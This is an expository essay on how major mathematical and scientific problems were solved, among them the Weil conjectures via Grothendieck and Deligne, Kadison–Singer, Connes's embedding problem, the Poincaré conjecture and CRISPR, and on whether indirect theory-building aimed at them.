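Weil's conjectures extend this pattern to smooth spaces of any dimension n, defined by any number of polynomial equations over a field with q elements. If Nₛ is the number of points over the field with qˢ elements, one can collect all the counts in a single function:

Z(t) = exp(N₁t + N₂t²/2 + N₃t³/3 + …)

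For the curve above, Z(t) = (1 + 3t + 5t²)/((1 − t)(1 − 5t)).

*Rationality* is the claim that Z(t) is always one polynomial divided by another. It means that a finite list of numbers determines every count. Each count is the sum of the s-th powers of some of these numbers minus the sum of the s-th powers of the others. For the curve, the count is 1 + 5^s − α^s − β^s.

The *functional equation* is a symmetry of this list. Replacing each number x by qⁿ/x only reorders the list. For the curve, this swaps 1 with 5 and α with β.

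Weil's claim about the *size of the roots*, also called the Riemann hypothesis over finite fields, is that the absolute value of every number on the list is a whole power of √q, between 1 and qⁿ. This makes the counts useful as estimates. For example, the number of points on an elliptic curve over a field with q elements differs from q + 1 by at most 2√q. Over the field with 5¹⁰ elements, nearly ten million, the difference is at most 6,250.

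Finally, there is a *link to topology*. The same equations have complex solutions, which form a continuous shape, and its number of holes in each dimension equals the number of roots of the corresponding size. The complex points of an elliptic curve form the surface of a doughnut, which has one connected piece, two independent loops and one closed surface. These counts match the list for our curve, which has one number of size 1, two of size √5 and one of size 5. McLarty (2003) remarks in *The Rising Sea* that the topology of a continuous shape seems "worlds apart" from arithmetic over finite fields.

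Schneps writes in *The Grothendieck-Serre Correspondence*, a review of the two mathematicians' published letters, that Weil had already proved the conjectures for curves and for a family of higher-dimensional spaces called abelian varieties. The hard part was proving them for every other kind of space.

### The nut and the sea

In his 1980s memoir *Récoltes et Semailles*, Grothendieck compares a theorem to a nut. One way to open it is to strike hard with a chisel at different points until the shell cracks. The other is to soak it for weeks or months, until light pressure is enough and, in McLarty's translation, "the shell opens like a perfectly ripened avocado". His rising sea is another image for this second way. The water advances so quietly that nothing seems to happen, but it eventually dissolves the hard ground in its path. The sea stands for a theory that goes well beyond the theorem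 to be proved.

Arthur Ogus, a mathematician at Berkeley, gives a more practical version in Jackson's biographical article *Comme Appelé du Néant*. He recalls Grothendieck's view that you are not ready to work on proving something until it looks almost obvious, and that you should prepare the way first.

Grothendieck thought of Jean-Pierre Serre as someone who generally used the chisel. He also said that Serre was at the origin of most of his ideas between 1955 and 1970, and according to McLarty these include every major step towards the Weil conjectures. So the main example of the rising sea was a collaboration that used both styles.

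### From Weil's strategy to étale cohomology

Weil had sketched a way to prove the conjectures using topology. The Frobenius map raises each coordinate of a point to the q-th power. It leaves a point unchanged exactly when the point's coordinates lie in the field with q elements. Applying it twice leaves a point unchanged exactly when the coordinates lie in the field with q² elements, and so on. Counting solutions therefore amounts to counting fixed points.

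Topologists already had a tool for that, *cohomology*, which attaches to a shape one vector space for each dimension. The sizes of these spaces record the shape's holes. A map from the shape to itself acts on each space as a matrix. By the Lefschetz fixed-point theorem, the number of fixed points is the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues in dimension zero, minus the sum in dimension one, plus the sum in dimension two, and so on. If this worked for the curve above, Frobenius would act as 1 in dimension zero, as a matrix with eigenvalues α and β in dimension one, and as 5 in dimension two. The count would be 1 − (α + β) + 5 = 1 + 3 + 5 = 9.

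McLarty writes that a suitable cohomology would have reduced the conjectures to a pair of graduate exercises in linear algebra. This turned out to be too optimistic for the conjecture about the size of the roots. No such cohomology existed at the time. The points of a space over a finite field are isolated from each other, so there is no continuous structure to study with topology.

Serre took up the problem in about 1953 and explained it to Grothendieck in cohomological terms around 1955. Serre's tool was the *sheaf*, which assigns to each open region of a space the functions (or other data) that live on it, with rules for restricting them to smaller regions and gluing them together. In a 1955 paper, Serre used sheaves to define a cohomology for spaces given by polynomials. This cohomology became standard, but he knew that it could not prove the conjectures. Over a field built from remainders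 modulo 5, its coefficients also satisfy 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 0, so a fixed-point formula could at best give the number of points modulo 5. Our curve has 9 points, but the formula would give 4. Serre then tried other coefficients, called Witt vectors, which avoid this difficulty, but that attempt also failed.

Grothendieck's first major contribution was to separate cohomology from the kind of space it had come from. Members of Henri Cartan's seminar in Paris had noticed that the cohomology of spaces and the cohomology of groups follow the same pattern, but they still needed a different construction for each. The construction for spaces worked only if any two points have non-overlapping regions around them. This condition fails when polynomials define the open regions. On a curve, each such region is the whole curve with finitely many points removed, so any two of them overlap.

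In early 1955 Grothendieck was in Kansas, planning a course on a forthcoming book by Cartan and Samuel Eilenberg. He had not been able to see the book, so he worked out the subject for himself, as the letters in *Grothendieck-Serre Correspondence* (Grothendieck and Serre, 2025; first published in French in 2001) show. He told Serre in February that he liked to put together under one heading "all sorts of things, which are not much fun when taken individually". The resulting paper, known as *Tôhoku* after the journal that published it in 1957, lists a few axioms about how sheaves relate to each other and shows that anything satisfying them has a cohomology. After that, a mathematician who found the right kind of sheaf for finite fields would get its cohomology without a new construction. The paper turned a few pages of definitions into 102 pages of theory, and according to McLarty many people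 thought this out of all proportion to the problem.

Grothendieck next introduced *schemes*. A commutative ring is a system in which one can add, subtract and multiply, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. In Grothendieck's theory, every such ring defines a space whose points are the ring's prime ideals, which generalise prime numbers. For example, the ring of whole numbers gives a space with one point for each prime and one more that corresponds to the rational numbers. The equation y² = x³ + x + 1 defines a single scheme over that space. The part above the point 5 is the curve whose points we counted, the part above 7 is the curve modulo 7, and the part above the extra point is the curve over the rationals, from which one gets the doughnut. This scheme therefore connects the arithmetic and the topology that Weil had linked.

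Wolfgang Krull had presented an early version of the idea in a Paris lecture before the Second World War, taking all the prime ideals of a ring as points. His audience laughed, and he dropped it. McLarty suggests that Krull pursued the generality only for its own sake, and that the general theory may have been able to survive only once there were hard theorems for it to help prove. By the late 1950s several people in Paris had versions of schemes with restrictions on the rings. According to Serre, Grothendieck was original in believing that the definition could work without restrictions.

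Schemes still had too few open regions, so in 1958 Serre proposed using coverings of a space in place of small regions. For example, no open region of the line with zero removed has a function √x, because going once around zero turns each square root into the other. But on the curve y² = x, which has two points above each point of this line, √x is the coordinate y. Using coverings like this one, Serre constructed the one-dimensional part of the cohomology that Weil's strategy needed.

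Grothendieck was in the audience and immediately told Serre that the same idea would work in every dimension. Serre later told McLarty that he was "absolutely unconvinced", because he felt he had forced his own construction to work. He changed his mind within months. Grothendieck modified the coverings slightly and called them *étale*. During the early 1960s, he and his collaborators developed étale cohomology in his seminar near Paris. Its coefficients are built from integers modulo powers of a prime ℓ different from the field's characteristic. For an elliptic curve, the degree-one part is essentially the tower of points that Wiles later used, with ℓ as its prime.

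By April 1963, Grothendieck could prove rationality and the link to topology. Schneps thinks he probably had the functional equation by the end of 1966. He still relied on Serre for particular constructions. In the spring of 1963, for instance, he wanted a formula for certain sheaves on curves and knew what properties its terms should have, but could not define those terms. He wrote to Serre, who within days recognised that a known object, the Swan representation, did what he wanted.

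### Dwork and the standard conjectures

Bernard Dwork, an American mathematician, proved rationality before Grothendieck did. In November 1959, Serre wrote to tell Grothendieck that Dwork had telephoned John Tate to announce a proof. Dwork's proof used no new cohomology, and it also covered spaces with singular points, which Weil had excluded.

Dwork worked with p-adic numbers, where a number is small if it is divisible by a high power of the prime p. He showed that Z(t), viewed p-adically, is a quotient of two power series that converge everywhere. The coefficients of Z(t) are also whole numbers that do not grow too fast in the ordinary sense. A power series with both properties must be a quotient of two polynomials. Schneps quotes a memorial article in which Nicholas Katz and Tate recall that the proof did not fit at all with the widespread idea that the conjectures would, and should, be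 proved using a suitable cohomology.

Dwork's direct attack succeeded, but it proved only one of the four claims, rationality. Grothendieck's later proof of rationality was more general and also connected the numbers on the list with the holes of a shape. Judging from the letters, Dwork's result seems to have had little or no effect on Grothendieck's plans.

The fixed-point formula shows that eigenvalues determine the counts, but not how large the eigenvalues are, so it did not settle the size of the roots. In August 1965 Grothendieck sent Serre two statements that he hoped would settle it. These and some related statements became known as the *standard conjectures*, which Enrico Bombieri formulated independently at about the same time.

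The conjectures concern algebraic cycles, which are formal combinations of smaller spaces inside a given one, such as curves on a surface. Grothendieck's conjecture A is that repeatedly cutting large cycles with a hyperplane matches them one-to-one with small ones, up to a suitable equivalence. He expected this to show that the polynomials in Z(t) have the right kind of coefficients. Conjecture B is that a certain number, calculated from how cycles intersect, is positive for every nonzero cycle. He expected this to give the size of the polynomials' roots.

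The elliptic curve shows why positivity would help. One can add points on it, so for any whole numbers m and n there is a map that takes a point P to m copies of P minus n copies of its Frobenius image. The degree of this map, roughly the number of points it sends to each point, is m² + 3mn + 5n². For another elliptic curve over the same field, the formula has some whole number c in place of 3. A degree is never negative, whatever m and n are, so c² is at most 4 × 5. The polynomial T² + cT + 5 therefore cannot have two different real roots. Its roots are complex conjugates whose product is 5, so each has absolute value √5. Conjecture B would provide a similar positive quantity in every dimension.

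Grothendieck did not know how to prove either conjecture. He wrote that somebody needed to invent a way of deforming a cycle to push it off to infinity, and that he was writing to Serre "because I have no ideas". In 2004, Jackson described the standard conjectures as still inaccessible. Serre's notes to the letters mention a related theorem, about cohomology alone, that Grothendieck had hoped to get from conjecture A. Grothendieck had planned it as a step towards the Weil conjectures. Pierre Deligne proved it about fifteen years later, when the Weil conjectures had already been proved, in the sequel to his paper on the last of them.

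### Deligne's last step

Deligne, who had been Grothendieck's student, announced a proof of the last conjecture in lectures at Cambridge in the summer of 1973 and published it in 1974. He found a way around the standard conjectures instead of proving them. Jackson reports that one of Deligne's key ideas came from a paper by R. A. Rankin on the classical theory of modular forms, which Grothendieck did not know. According to Tate, the last conjecture needed a more classical ingredient: "That was Grothendieck's blind spot."

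Deligne cut the space into slices that depend on a single parameter. The eigenvalues of Frobenius on the cohomology of these slices can be combined into an infinite product with one factor for each slice. Grothendieck's theory shows that this product is a rational function and restricts where it can become infinite. To estimate the coefficients of modular forms, Rankin had worked with their squares, because squares are never negative. Deligne did something similar with higher and higher even powers of the eigenvalues. For even powers, no factor in the product has a negative coefficient, so no factor can become infinite closer to zero than the whole product does. The restriction on the whole product therefore bounds the eigenvalues for every slice.

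Each bound is slightly too weak, but the error does not grow with the power. To see why that is enough, suppose that for the root α of our curve one knew only that

|α|²ᵏ ≤ 5 × (√5)²ᵏ

for every k. Taking k = 1 gives |α| ≤ 5, which is poor. With k = 10 the bound is about 2.42, with k = 100 it is about 2.25, and as k grows it approaches √5, which is about 2.236. So |α| is at most √5. The functional equation pairs α with 5/α, which obeys the same bound, so |α| must be exactly √5.

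Steven Landsburg, on his blog The Big Questions, describes Deligne's method as soaking the problem in Grothendieck's sea and then taking out a chisel at the last minute. This seems fair, as long as it isn't taken to mean that Grothendieck's theory had nearly solved the problem by itself. Grothendieck had been stuck on this conjecture since at least 1965. But Deligne used étale cohomology at every stage, and he could not have applied Rankin's device without Grothendieck's results about the infinite product. Scharlau, in *Who Is Alexander Grothendieck?*, says that the rebuilding of algebraic geometry made possible Deligne's final step, Gerd Faltings's later proof of the Mordell conjecture, and Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

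### Serre's question

Grothendieck left his research institute in 1970 in a dispute over military funding and largely withdrew from the mathematical world. In 1986, after reading parts of *Récoltes et Semailles*, Serre wrote to ask him why he had abandoned his work. In the letter, which Schneps quotes, Serre accepts that dissolving problems in a rising tide of general theories had worked for algebraic geometry and, before that, for topological vector spaces. He is less sure about number theory, and asks whether Grothendieck had realised, around 1968 to 1970, that the method "was powerless against this type of question" and that such questions called for a style he did not like.

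Landsburg knew of no reply, but Schneps says there was one, which the published volume omits. Grothendieck referred Serre to a passage in the memoir about the spiritual stagnation he had felt after years of doing nothing but mathematics, and his need to change his life completely. After reading the memoir, Schneps finds it impossible to believe that he thought his methods had reached a dead end. In the 1980s he was still writing thousands of pages of new mathematical plans.

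Serre may have had a point about the method even if he was wrong about why Grothendieck left. Grothendieck wanted to explain why étale cohomology gives matching answers for different choices of ℓ, and thought these answers all reflected a more basic object, which he called a *motive*. To define motives as he wished, he needed conjecture A. Deligne told Jackson that the main obstacle was constructing enough algebraic cycles, that he thinks Grothendieck "tried very hard and he failed", and that nobody had succeeded since. The one part of the Weil conjectures that Grothendieck did not prove was proved by a method of the kind Serre had in mind.

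### Was the theory aimed at the conjectures?

Grothendieck built his theory with the Weil conjectures in mind from early on. *Tôhoku* mentions them when it calls the older restriction on spaces a limitation. At the 1958 International Congress of Mathematicians, he said that the precise goal of the work on schemes was the kind of cohomology Weil needed, and Schneps says he developed the ℓ-adic version specifically for this purpose. When Serre wrote to him about his own attempts, Grothendieck replied that he was not very excited because he already had a sketch of a proof.

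This makes it a case of theory-building that aimed at the conjectures by an indirect method. McLarty follows the work up to about 1958 and finds "not one step dealing specifically with the Weil conjectures", yet Grothendieck had a good reason to think that the steps would help. He knew in advance from Weil's strategy which properties the new cohomology should have and what would follow from them. So he could have answered yes, with an argument, to Nate Soares's question of whether success on the theory's own terms would make the hard part smaller. But general theories often fail to help with the problem that prompted them. Katz told Jackson that when less gifted people take the same approach, it leads to what most people would call "sterile generalities".

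Even Grothendieck's argument was incomplete. Weil's cohomological strategy was enough for three of the four claims, but the fourth, about the size of the roots, needed something more, and Grothendieck spent years looking for it in the standard conjectures. The theory also took an amount of work that hardly anyone could match. His colleague David Ruelle recalled him working on the foundations twelve hours a day, seven days a week, for ten years, and said he had reached level zero of a building that needed ten more levels.

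The aim also changed along the way. Robert Thomason, a mathematician whom Landsburg knew, thought Grothendieck succeeded because he wanted to understand geometry, while other people wanted to prove a theorem. Katz says Grothendieck valued the conjectures as the tip of an iceberg. When Katz and a colleague explained Deligne's proof to Grothendieck over dinner in July 1973, Grothendieck was excited but disappointed that it left the standard conjectures open. Deligne told Jackson that Grothendieck would have been very interested in a proof using motives, because it would have meant somebody had developed the theory. In Deligne's opinion, Grothendieck's failure to develop it himself probably frustrated him far more than not having proved the last Weil conjecture.

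## Which other central problems in mathematics were solved from a different field?

Deligne finished proving the Weil conjectures using a technique from a neighbouring part of number theory. Three other cases count as transfer because most of the decisive method came from outside the problem's original field. Computer scientists who studied networks solved the Kadison–Singer problem, a question about quantum measurement. A theorem about questioning players who share quantum particles settled Connes's embedding problem, which concerns algebras of infinite matrices. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about shapes, using an equation similar to the one for heat flow. In all three cases, other people had already restated the problem in terms that researchers in the second field could use.

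### The Kadison–Singer problem

In quantum mechanics, nobody can exactly measure certain pairs of quantities, such as a particle's position and momentum, at the same time. Suppose physicists know everything about a system's state with respect to a set of quantities that can be measured together, and the set is as large as possible. In 1959, prompted by a remark of the physicist Paul Dirac, Richard Kadison and Isadore Singer asked whether that knowledge fixes the whole state. They proved that it does not for a particle on a continuous line. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘Outsiders’ Crack 50-Year-Old Math Problem* (2015), they guessed that the answer would also be no if space were "granular", but did not commit themselves in print.

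The granular case became the Kadison–Singer problem. Its quantities are infinite matrices, and the compatible ones are the diagonal matrices. A state assigns a number to each matrix, roughly the average result of measuring it, and a state is *pure* if it is not a mixture of other states. The problem asks whether every pure state on the diagonal matrices extends in only one way to all bounded matrices. The answer is easily yes for states that come from an ordinary vector. The hard cases are the other pure states, which exist only by the axiom of choice and which nobody can write down. Marcus and Srivastava (2017) concede in *The Solution of the Kadison-Singer Problem* that such states cannot arise in any physical situation.

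Specialists removed these states from the problem. Kadison and Singer had already shown that a yes would follow from a statement about *paving*. It says that if a matrix has only zeros on its diagonal, its rows and columns can be sorted in the same way into a limited number of groups, so that each group's block is much smaller, as an operator, than the whole matrix. In 1979 Joel Anderson showed that it was enough to prove this for finite matrices, provided the number of groups does not grow with the size of the matrix. Anyone who knows linear algebra can understand that version. In 2005 Peter Casazza, Janet Tremain and two co-authors showed that the problem was equivalent to leading open problems in about a dozen areas, including Casazza's own field of signal processing.

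Casazza and three colleagues also formed a group to settle the problem or one of its equivalents. They failed, but the Mathematical Sciences Institutes credit them with resolving a 28-year-old version of the paving conjecture and refuting a generalisation, which people had believed, of a known theorem. The answer to the original problem turned out to be yes, but Casazza later said that the specialists had all been convinced it was no, "so none of us was actually trying to prove it".

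In 2004, Nik Weaver formulated the version that led to the proof. It concerns collections of vectors that are balanced, meaning that the squares of the vectors' components along any direction add up to 1. Every vector must also be short, with squared length at most some small number δ. Weaver conjectured that any such collection can be split into two groups so that neither has nearly all of the total in any direction, with a bound that does not depend on the dimension. Long vectors can make this impossible, and according to the conjecture they are the only kind of obstacle. For example, if the collection consists only of vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, each vector supplies the whole total in its own direction, so whichever group contains it has the whole total there.

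Marcus and Srivastava explain the difficulty with two examples. In the first, each axis has several identical short vectors along it, say 16 on each of a million axes. These are easy to split by hand, with eight from each axis going into each group. Assigning each vector by coin toss would almost certainly fail, because all 16 vectors on an axis land in the same group with probability 1 in 32,768, so this would happen on about 30 of the axes. In the second example, the vectors point in random directions. Coin tosses now work nearly every time, but there is no obvious way to sort the vectors by hand. A proof has to cover both examples and everything in between. The standard theorem about random matrices gives a good split only if the vectors get shorter as the dimension grows, which is not enough for Kadison–Singer.

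### From networks to vectors

Daniel Spielman, a computer scientist at Yale, was studying how to thin out a network while preserving its essential properties. With Joshua Batson and Nikhil Srivastava, he proved that every network has a close approximation with few connections, if the remaining connections can be given new weights. For example, with about 100 connections per node, the electrical energy of the thinned network is always between 0.81 and 1.21 times that of the original, up to an overall scale. The proof hardly used networks, because its main theorem was about sums of vectors. The new weights could vary wildly, so a natural next question was whether they could all be equal.

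In 2008 Spielman described his work to Gil Kalai, a mathematician at the Hebrew University and Yale. Kalai noticed that it resembled the Kadison–Singer problem, and the version of Spielman's problem with equal weights turned out to be essentially Weaver's conjecture. In network terms, the conjecture is that if no single connection is too important, one can colour the connections red and blue so that each colour alone behaves electrically much like the whole network. Spielman, who was not looking for a new problem, said in *Effort to model Facebook yields key to famous math problem* (2014) that this one was "identical to something we conjectured to be true in our work".

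He thought it might take a few weeks, but it took five years. He worked with Srivastava and Adam Marcus, and they ran millions of simulations without finding a counterexample, which was evidence for the answer that the specialists thought was wrong. When Marcus's fellowship ended after the fourth year, he took a job at a local start-up and came to Yale about once a week to continue the work.

The proof in *Interlacing Families II* (Marcus, Spielman and Srivastava, 2013) assigns a polynomial to every possible split. The polynomial's largest root measures how unbalanced the split is in its worst direction. The proof then averages the polynomials over all splits. The roots of an average usually reveal little about the original polynomials. For example, the average of (x − 1)(x − 2) and (x − 5)(x − 6) is x² − 7x + 16, which has no real roots.

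Polynomials whose roots *interlace* behave better, because at least one of them has a largest root no bigger than that of their average. Roots interlace when one list of numbers separates the roots of every polynomial. For example, 3 lies between the two roots of x(x − 4) and also between those of (x − 2)(x − 6). The average of these polynomials is x² − 6x + 6, whose larger root is about 4.73. At that point the values of the two original polynomials cancel, so at least one is not negative. Beyond 3, each polynomial is negative until its larger root, so the one that isn't negative at 4.73 must have its larger root at or below 4.73. That polynomial is x(x − 4), whose larger root is 4.

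Marcus and colleagues proved that this holds at every stage if one assigns the vectors to groups one at a time and averages over the choices still to come. So at each stage, at least one of the two groups is a safe choice for the next vector, and some complete split is at least as balanced as the average polynomial indicates. To bound the largest root of that average, they generalised the argument that Batson, Spielman and Srivastava had used for networks. The result is that each group's share in any direction is at most

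(1/√2 + √δ)²

For δ = 1/18 this bound is 8/9, which is enough to prove Weaver's conjecture. For δ = 1/10,000 it is about 0.514, so every direction is divided almost evenly. The theorem doesn't give a way to find such a split, and such splits may be extremely rare.

### Connes's embedding problem

Alain Connes posed his embedding problem in 1976, in the theory of von Neumann algebras, which are systems of operators similar to infinite matrices. Some of these algebras have a trace, which behaves like the average of a finite matrix's diagonal entries. The problem is, roughly, whether for any finite list of elements in such an algebra there are finite matrices whose products have nearly the same traces as the corresponding products of those elements. Specialists in operator algebras proved the problem equivalent to a conjecture of Eberhard Kirchberg and connected it with several others in their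 field, but these links did not produce an answer.

The solution began with a problem from physics. Two people in separate laboratories make measurements on a shared quantum system, and a table lists how likely each pair of results is for each pair of measurements. Two mathematical models describe their separation. In the *tensor product* model, each person has a separate space of states, and the shared system's space is the product of the two. In the *commuting* model, there is a single space, and the only requirement is that the order in which the two people measure makes no difference. The models agree if the spaces are finite-dimensional. Tsirelson's problem, named after the mathematician Boris Tsirelson, is whether the tensor product model can approximate every table that the commuting model allows.

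*Connes' embedding problem and Tsirelson's problem* (Junge, Navascues and colleagues, 2010) showed that a positive answer to Connes's problem would imply a positive answer to Tsirelson's. A single table that the commuting model allows but the tensor product model cannot approximate would therefore refute Connes's conjecture. The paper also proved an implication in the other direction, using a stronger version of Tsirelson's problem, but the refutation does not depend on it.

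Computer scientists supplied such a table by studying games. A referee sends a question to each of two players, who cannot communicate, and decides from their answers whether they win. In one well-known game, the referee tosses two coins and shows one to each player. The players must give matching answers unless both coins are heads, in which case their answers must differ. With ordinary strategies they can win at most 75 per cent of the time, but if they share entangled particles they can win about 85 per cent. A game's *value* is the best winning rate the players can achieve. Each game has a tensor product value and a commuting value, one for each model of separation, and the commuting value is always at least as large as the tensor product value.

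MIP* stands for "multi-prover interactive proof", and the asterisk means that the provers (the players) may share entanglement. It is the class of problems for which a referee with limited computing time can check a yes answer by questioning the players. RE is the class of problems for which a computer with unlimited time can eventually confirm a yes answer. The standard example is the halting problem, determining whether a given program ever stops. Running a program can confirm that it stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method correctly identifies all the programs that run forever.

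Zhengfeng Ji and four co-authors proved in MIP* = RE (2020) that the two classes are the same. Their method turns any program into a game whose tensor product value is 1 if the program halts and at most 1/2 if it does not. Entangled players could therefore convince the referee that a program halts even if the referee could never run it long enough to see.

An existing procedure, the NPA hierarchy, calculates better and better upper bounds on a game's commuting value. One can write a program that runs this procedure on its own game and halts if it ever proves that the commuting value is below 1. If the program halted, its game would have tensor product value 1, and the commuting value would have to be 1 as well, so the proof would be wrong. The program therefore runs forever, so the tensor product value is at most 1/2. But the commuting value must be 1, because otherwise the procedure would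 eventually have proved that it was lower. Players can therefore win this game essentially always in the commuting model but at most half the time in the tensor product model, so the answer to both Tsirelson's problem and Connes's is no.

*The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) reaches the same conclusion without a self-referential program. If the two values were always equal, one could calculate lower and upper bounds on them side by side and so solve the halting problem, which is impossible. *MIPco=coRE* (2025) proves the 2020 paper's conjecture that, with commuting players, the referee can check exactly those problems for which a computer can eventually confirm a *no* answer.

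Junge and colleagues had published the link between entangled games and Connes's question ten years before Ji and his co-authors posted their proof, so anyone who studied these games in the 2010s could have known that the work bore on his question. However, the main theorem Ji and his co-authors proved is about computation, and it would have been a major result even if Connes had never asked his question. The case falls somewhere between transfer and by-product, depending on how much each of the five researchers cared about operator algebras.

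### The Poincaré conjecture

Any loop on the surface of a ball can be shrunk to a point without leaving the surface, but some loops on a doughnut cannot. In 1904 Henri Poincaré asked whether a three-dimensional space of finite extent, with no boundary, must be a three-dimensional sphere, up to stretching and bending, if every loop in it can be shrunk to a point. A three-dimensional sphere is the set of all points at distance 1 from a fixed centre in four-dimensional space.

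Direct attempts on the Poincaré conjecture went wrong from the start. *The Poincaré Conjecture* (Milnor 2000, revised 2004) recounts that Poincaré claimed in 1900 that a weaker property was enough to identify a sphere, then found a counterexample himself. In 1934 Henry Whitehead published a proof of the conjecture that relied on another false claim, and he too found the counterexample. John Stallings described his own failure in a 1965 paper, "How not to prove the Poincaré conjecture". *If it quacks like a sphere* (Ornes 2006) quotes his confession that he had "committed the sin of falsely proving" it. Stallings had tried to simplify the problem with a geometric trick, but every simplification hid a new complication, and he said the same had happened in every attempt he knew of. He took a long time to see his error and blamed the delay partly on a fear of being wrong.

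Topologists did prove the conjecture in other dimensions. It has a version in every dimension, and in 1960 Stephen Smale announced a proof for high dimensions. Stallings quickly followed with a different one, and Michael Freedman settled dimension four about twenty years later. The higher dimensions are easier because there is more room to move things apart. Two lines drawn on a sheet of paper usually cross, but in three-dimensional space they can be separated. Similarly, the two-dimensional disks that these arguments use can be moved off each other in dimension five and above, but not always in dimension three. According to *Manifold Destiny* (Nasar and Gruber, 2006), some failed attempts at the three-dimensional case also produced results that topologists still rely on, such as Dehn's Lemma and the Loop Theorem.

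William Thurston, a topologist at Princeton, turned the problem into one about geometry. Around 1980 he conjectured that one can cut every three-dimensional space of this kind along spheres and doughnut surfaces into pieces, each with one of eight standard geometries. This geometrization conjecture implies Poincaré's, because a space in which every loop shrinks to a point would have to have the geometry of a sphere.

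In 1982 Richard Hamilton, then at Cornell, introduced a way of reaching such a geometry. He let the rule for measuring distances, called the metric g, change over time according to

dg/dt = −2 Ric

where Ric is the Ricci curvature, a measure of how the space bends. Distances shrink in directions of positive curvature, and the curvature tends to even out as heat does in a metal rod. On a three-dimensional round sphere of radius r, the equation becomes d(r²)/dt = −4. A sphere of radius 2 therefore shrinks steadily and disappears at time 1. Hamilton proved that any space whose Ricci curvature is positive everywhere becomes round under this flow. He suspected that the flow could prove Thurston's conjecture, and Shing-Tung Yau, a geometer who became a close friend, urged him to concentrate on that.

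In general the flow develops singularities, where the curvature becomes infinite. A dumbbell shape, for example, can pinch off at its narrow neck. Hamilton planned to stop the flow just before that point, cut the neck, cap the ends and start again. But he could not rule out another kind of singularity, the "cigar", which might have made his plan impossible.

Perelman was a geometer from St Petersburg and an expert on Alexandrov spaces, a generalisation of curved spaces that allows corners. He had heard Hamilton lecture in the United States in the early 1990s. During a fellowship at Berkeley that began in 1993, he heard Hamilton say that he was working on the Poincaré conjecture, and Hamilton then told him where the work was stuck. Perelman realised that one of his own papers might help once somebody had dealt with the cigars. In 1996 he wrote Hamilton a long letter suggesting a way round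 the obstacle, got no reply, and decided to work alone.

Perelman posted the first of three papers in November 2002. He had shown that cigars cannot occur and that the surgery can be made to work. He also proved that if every loop in a space can be shrunk to a point, the flow with surgery removes the whole space in finite time, as *Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture* explains. Tracing the process backwards shows that the original space was a sphere, because the pieces that vanished were spheres and joining spheres at the cuts gives another sphere. His second paper, *Ricci flow with surgery on three-manifolds*, cites his 1994 lecture on spaces with curvature bounded below, the subject he had worked on before the flow.

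Mathematicians have continued to attempt direct topological proofs. Martin Dunwoody posted a five-page proof in 2002 that was found to be flawed within days. In *A Short Proof of the Poincaré Conjecture*, Dunwoody (2025) claims that the approach was sound and that he has repaired the proof. If other mathematicians confirm this, the geometric approach will have been quicker than the topological one but not necessary.

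### The people who translated the problems

Marcus told Quanta Magazine that his team could try the problem only because specialists in operator algebras "had already removed all the hardness" that belonged to their field, leaving a piece for which they lacked the techniques. He said he could not have stated the problem in the language of operator algebras at any time during the five years, and he rejected the idea that outsiders had solved it on their own. Perelman also relied on earlier specialists. Previous work had shown that the pieces remaining after the last surgery on a general three-dimensional space satisfy Thurston's conjecture, according to *An Illustrated Introduction to the Ricci Flow* (2022).

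Anderson, Weaver and Kalai connected the Kadison–Singer problem in operator algebras to networks, Junge and colleagues connected Connes's embedding problem to games with entangled players, and Thurston and Hamilton turned Poincaré's question into one about curvature. Frey similarly linked Fermat's equation to elliptic curves. Once these connections were known, Spielman's team and Perelman deliberately chose their problems and worked on them for years. Only their earlier work, on thinning networks and on Alexandrov spaces respectively, had other aims. Spielman was already studying networks when Kalai told him about the connection to Kadison–Singer.

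Translating a problem into another form doesn't always lead to a proof. Christos Papakyriakopoulos reduced the Poincaré conjecture to group theory in 1963, and Stallings's 1965 paper gave another such reduction. In 1983 David Gillman and Dale Rolfsen showed that the conjecture was equivalent to a special case of another topological conjecture. Nobody found a proof through any of these translations. Kadison–Singer had about a dozen equivalent forms, and the proof came through one of them. Unlike the others, the successful translations seem to have reached people who already had a method that nearly worked. Spielman could already thin networks if he could choose the weights, and Hamilton's flow already worked for spaces of positive curvature.

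It is hard to tell at the time which restatement will reach such people. For years after Weaver published his, he thought nobody had noticed it, apart from a mention in Casazza's survey and one paper expressing doubts about his approach. In June 2013 Marcus, who had been his undergraduate advisee ten years earlier, emailed him to say that he and his two coauthors thought they had proved Weaver's conjecture.

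## How often do advances in the natural sciences come from work aimed elsewhere?

The mathematical cases so far are a handful of famous successes, so they cannot show how common indirect success is. In the natural sciences and medicine, several teams have tried to count. They took finished advances, such as missiles or heart operations, traced them back to the research behind them, and asked whether the researchers had anything like the advance in mind. One team found that hardly any of the key research was undirected, and another found that about 70 per cent was. Both figures depend heavily on how far back the team looked and which advances it chose, and even a single advance can be hard to classify.

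### Gene editing, protein shapes and longitude

In 1987 researchers at Osaka University were sequencing a gene from the gut bacterium *E. coli* and found, beside it, a short piece of DNA that repeated several times at regular intervals. They didn't know what these repeats, later named CRISPR, did. A few years later Francisco Mojica, a microbiologist in Alicante, found similar repeats in a microbe from salt ponds and kept studying them. In 2005 his group and two others reported that the DNA between the repeats often matches the DNA of viruses, which suggested that microbes keep a record of past infections. Scientists at Danisco, a company that sold bacterial cultures for yoghurt and cheese, confirmed in 2007 that bacteria can become resistant to a virus by copying pieces of its DNA between the repeats.

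In 2012 Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and their colleagues showed that Cas9, a protein from this immune system, cuts DNA at sites that match a piece of RNA it carries. Changing the RNA changes where Cas9 cuts. Within months, several groups had used Cas9 to edit genes in human cells.

Other researchers had been building gene-editing tools on purpose since the 1990s. A zinc-finger nuclease joins a DNA-cutting enzyme to a chain of protein modules, each of which recognises about three letters of DNA. TALENs, which arrived around 2010, use modules that recognise one letter each. Both worked, and doctors were already testing zinc-finger nucleases on patients with HIV. But these tools need a new protein for every new target, whereas Cas9 needs only a new piece of RNA with about 20 letters that match the target.

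The purpose-built tools still helped CRISPR succeed. Their makers had shown that when you cut a gene at a chosen place, the cell's own repairs can alter it, so biologists knew what to do with Cas9 as soon as they learned they could direct where it cuts. The makers had also taken their parts from unrelated biology. Zinc fingers were first found in a frog protein, and the modules in TALENs come from bacteria that infect plants. The early work on CRISPR repeats had nothing to do with gene editing, but Charpentier and Doudna's paper already proposed it as a use.

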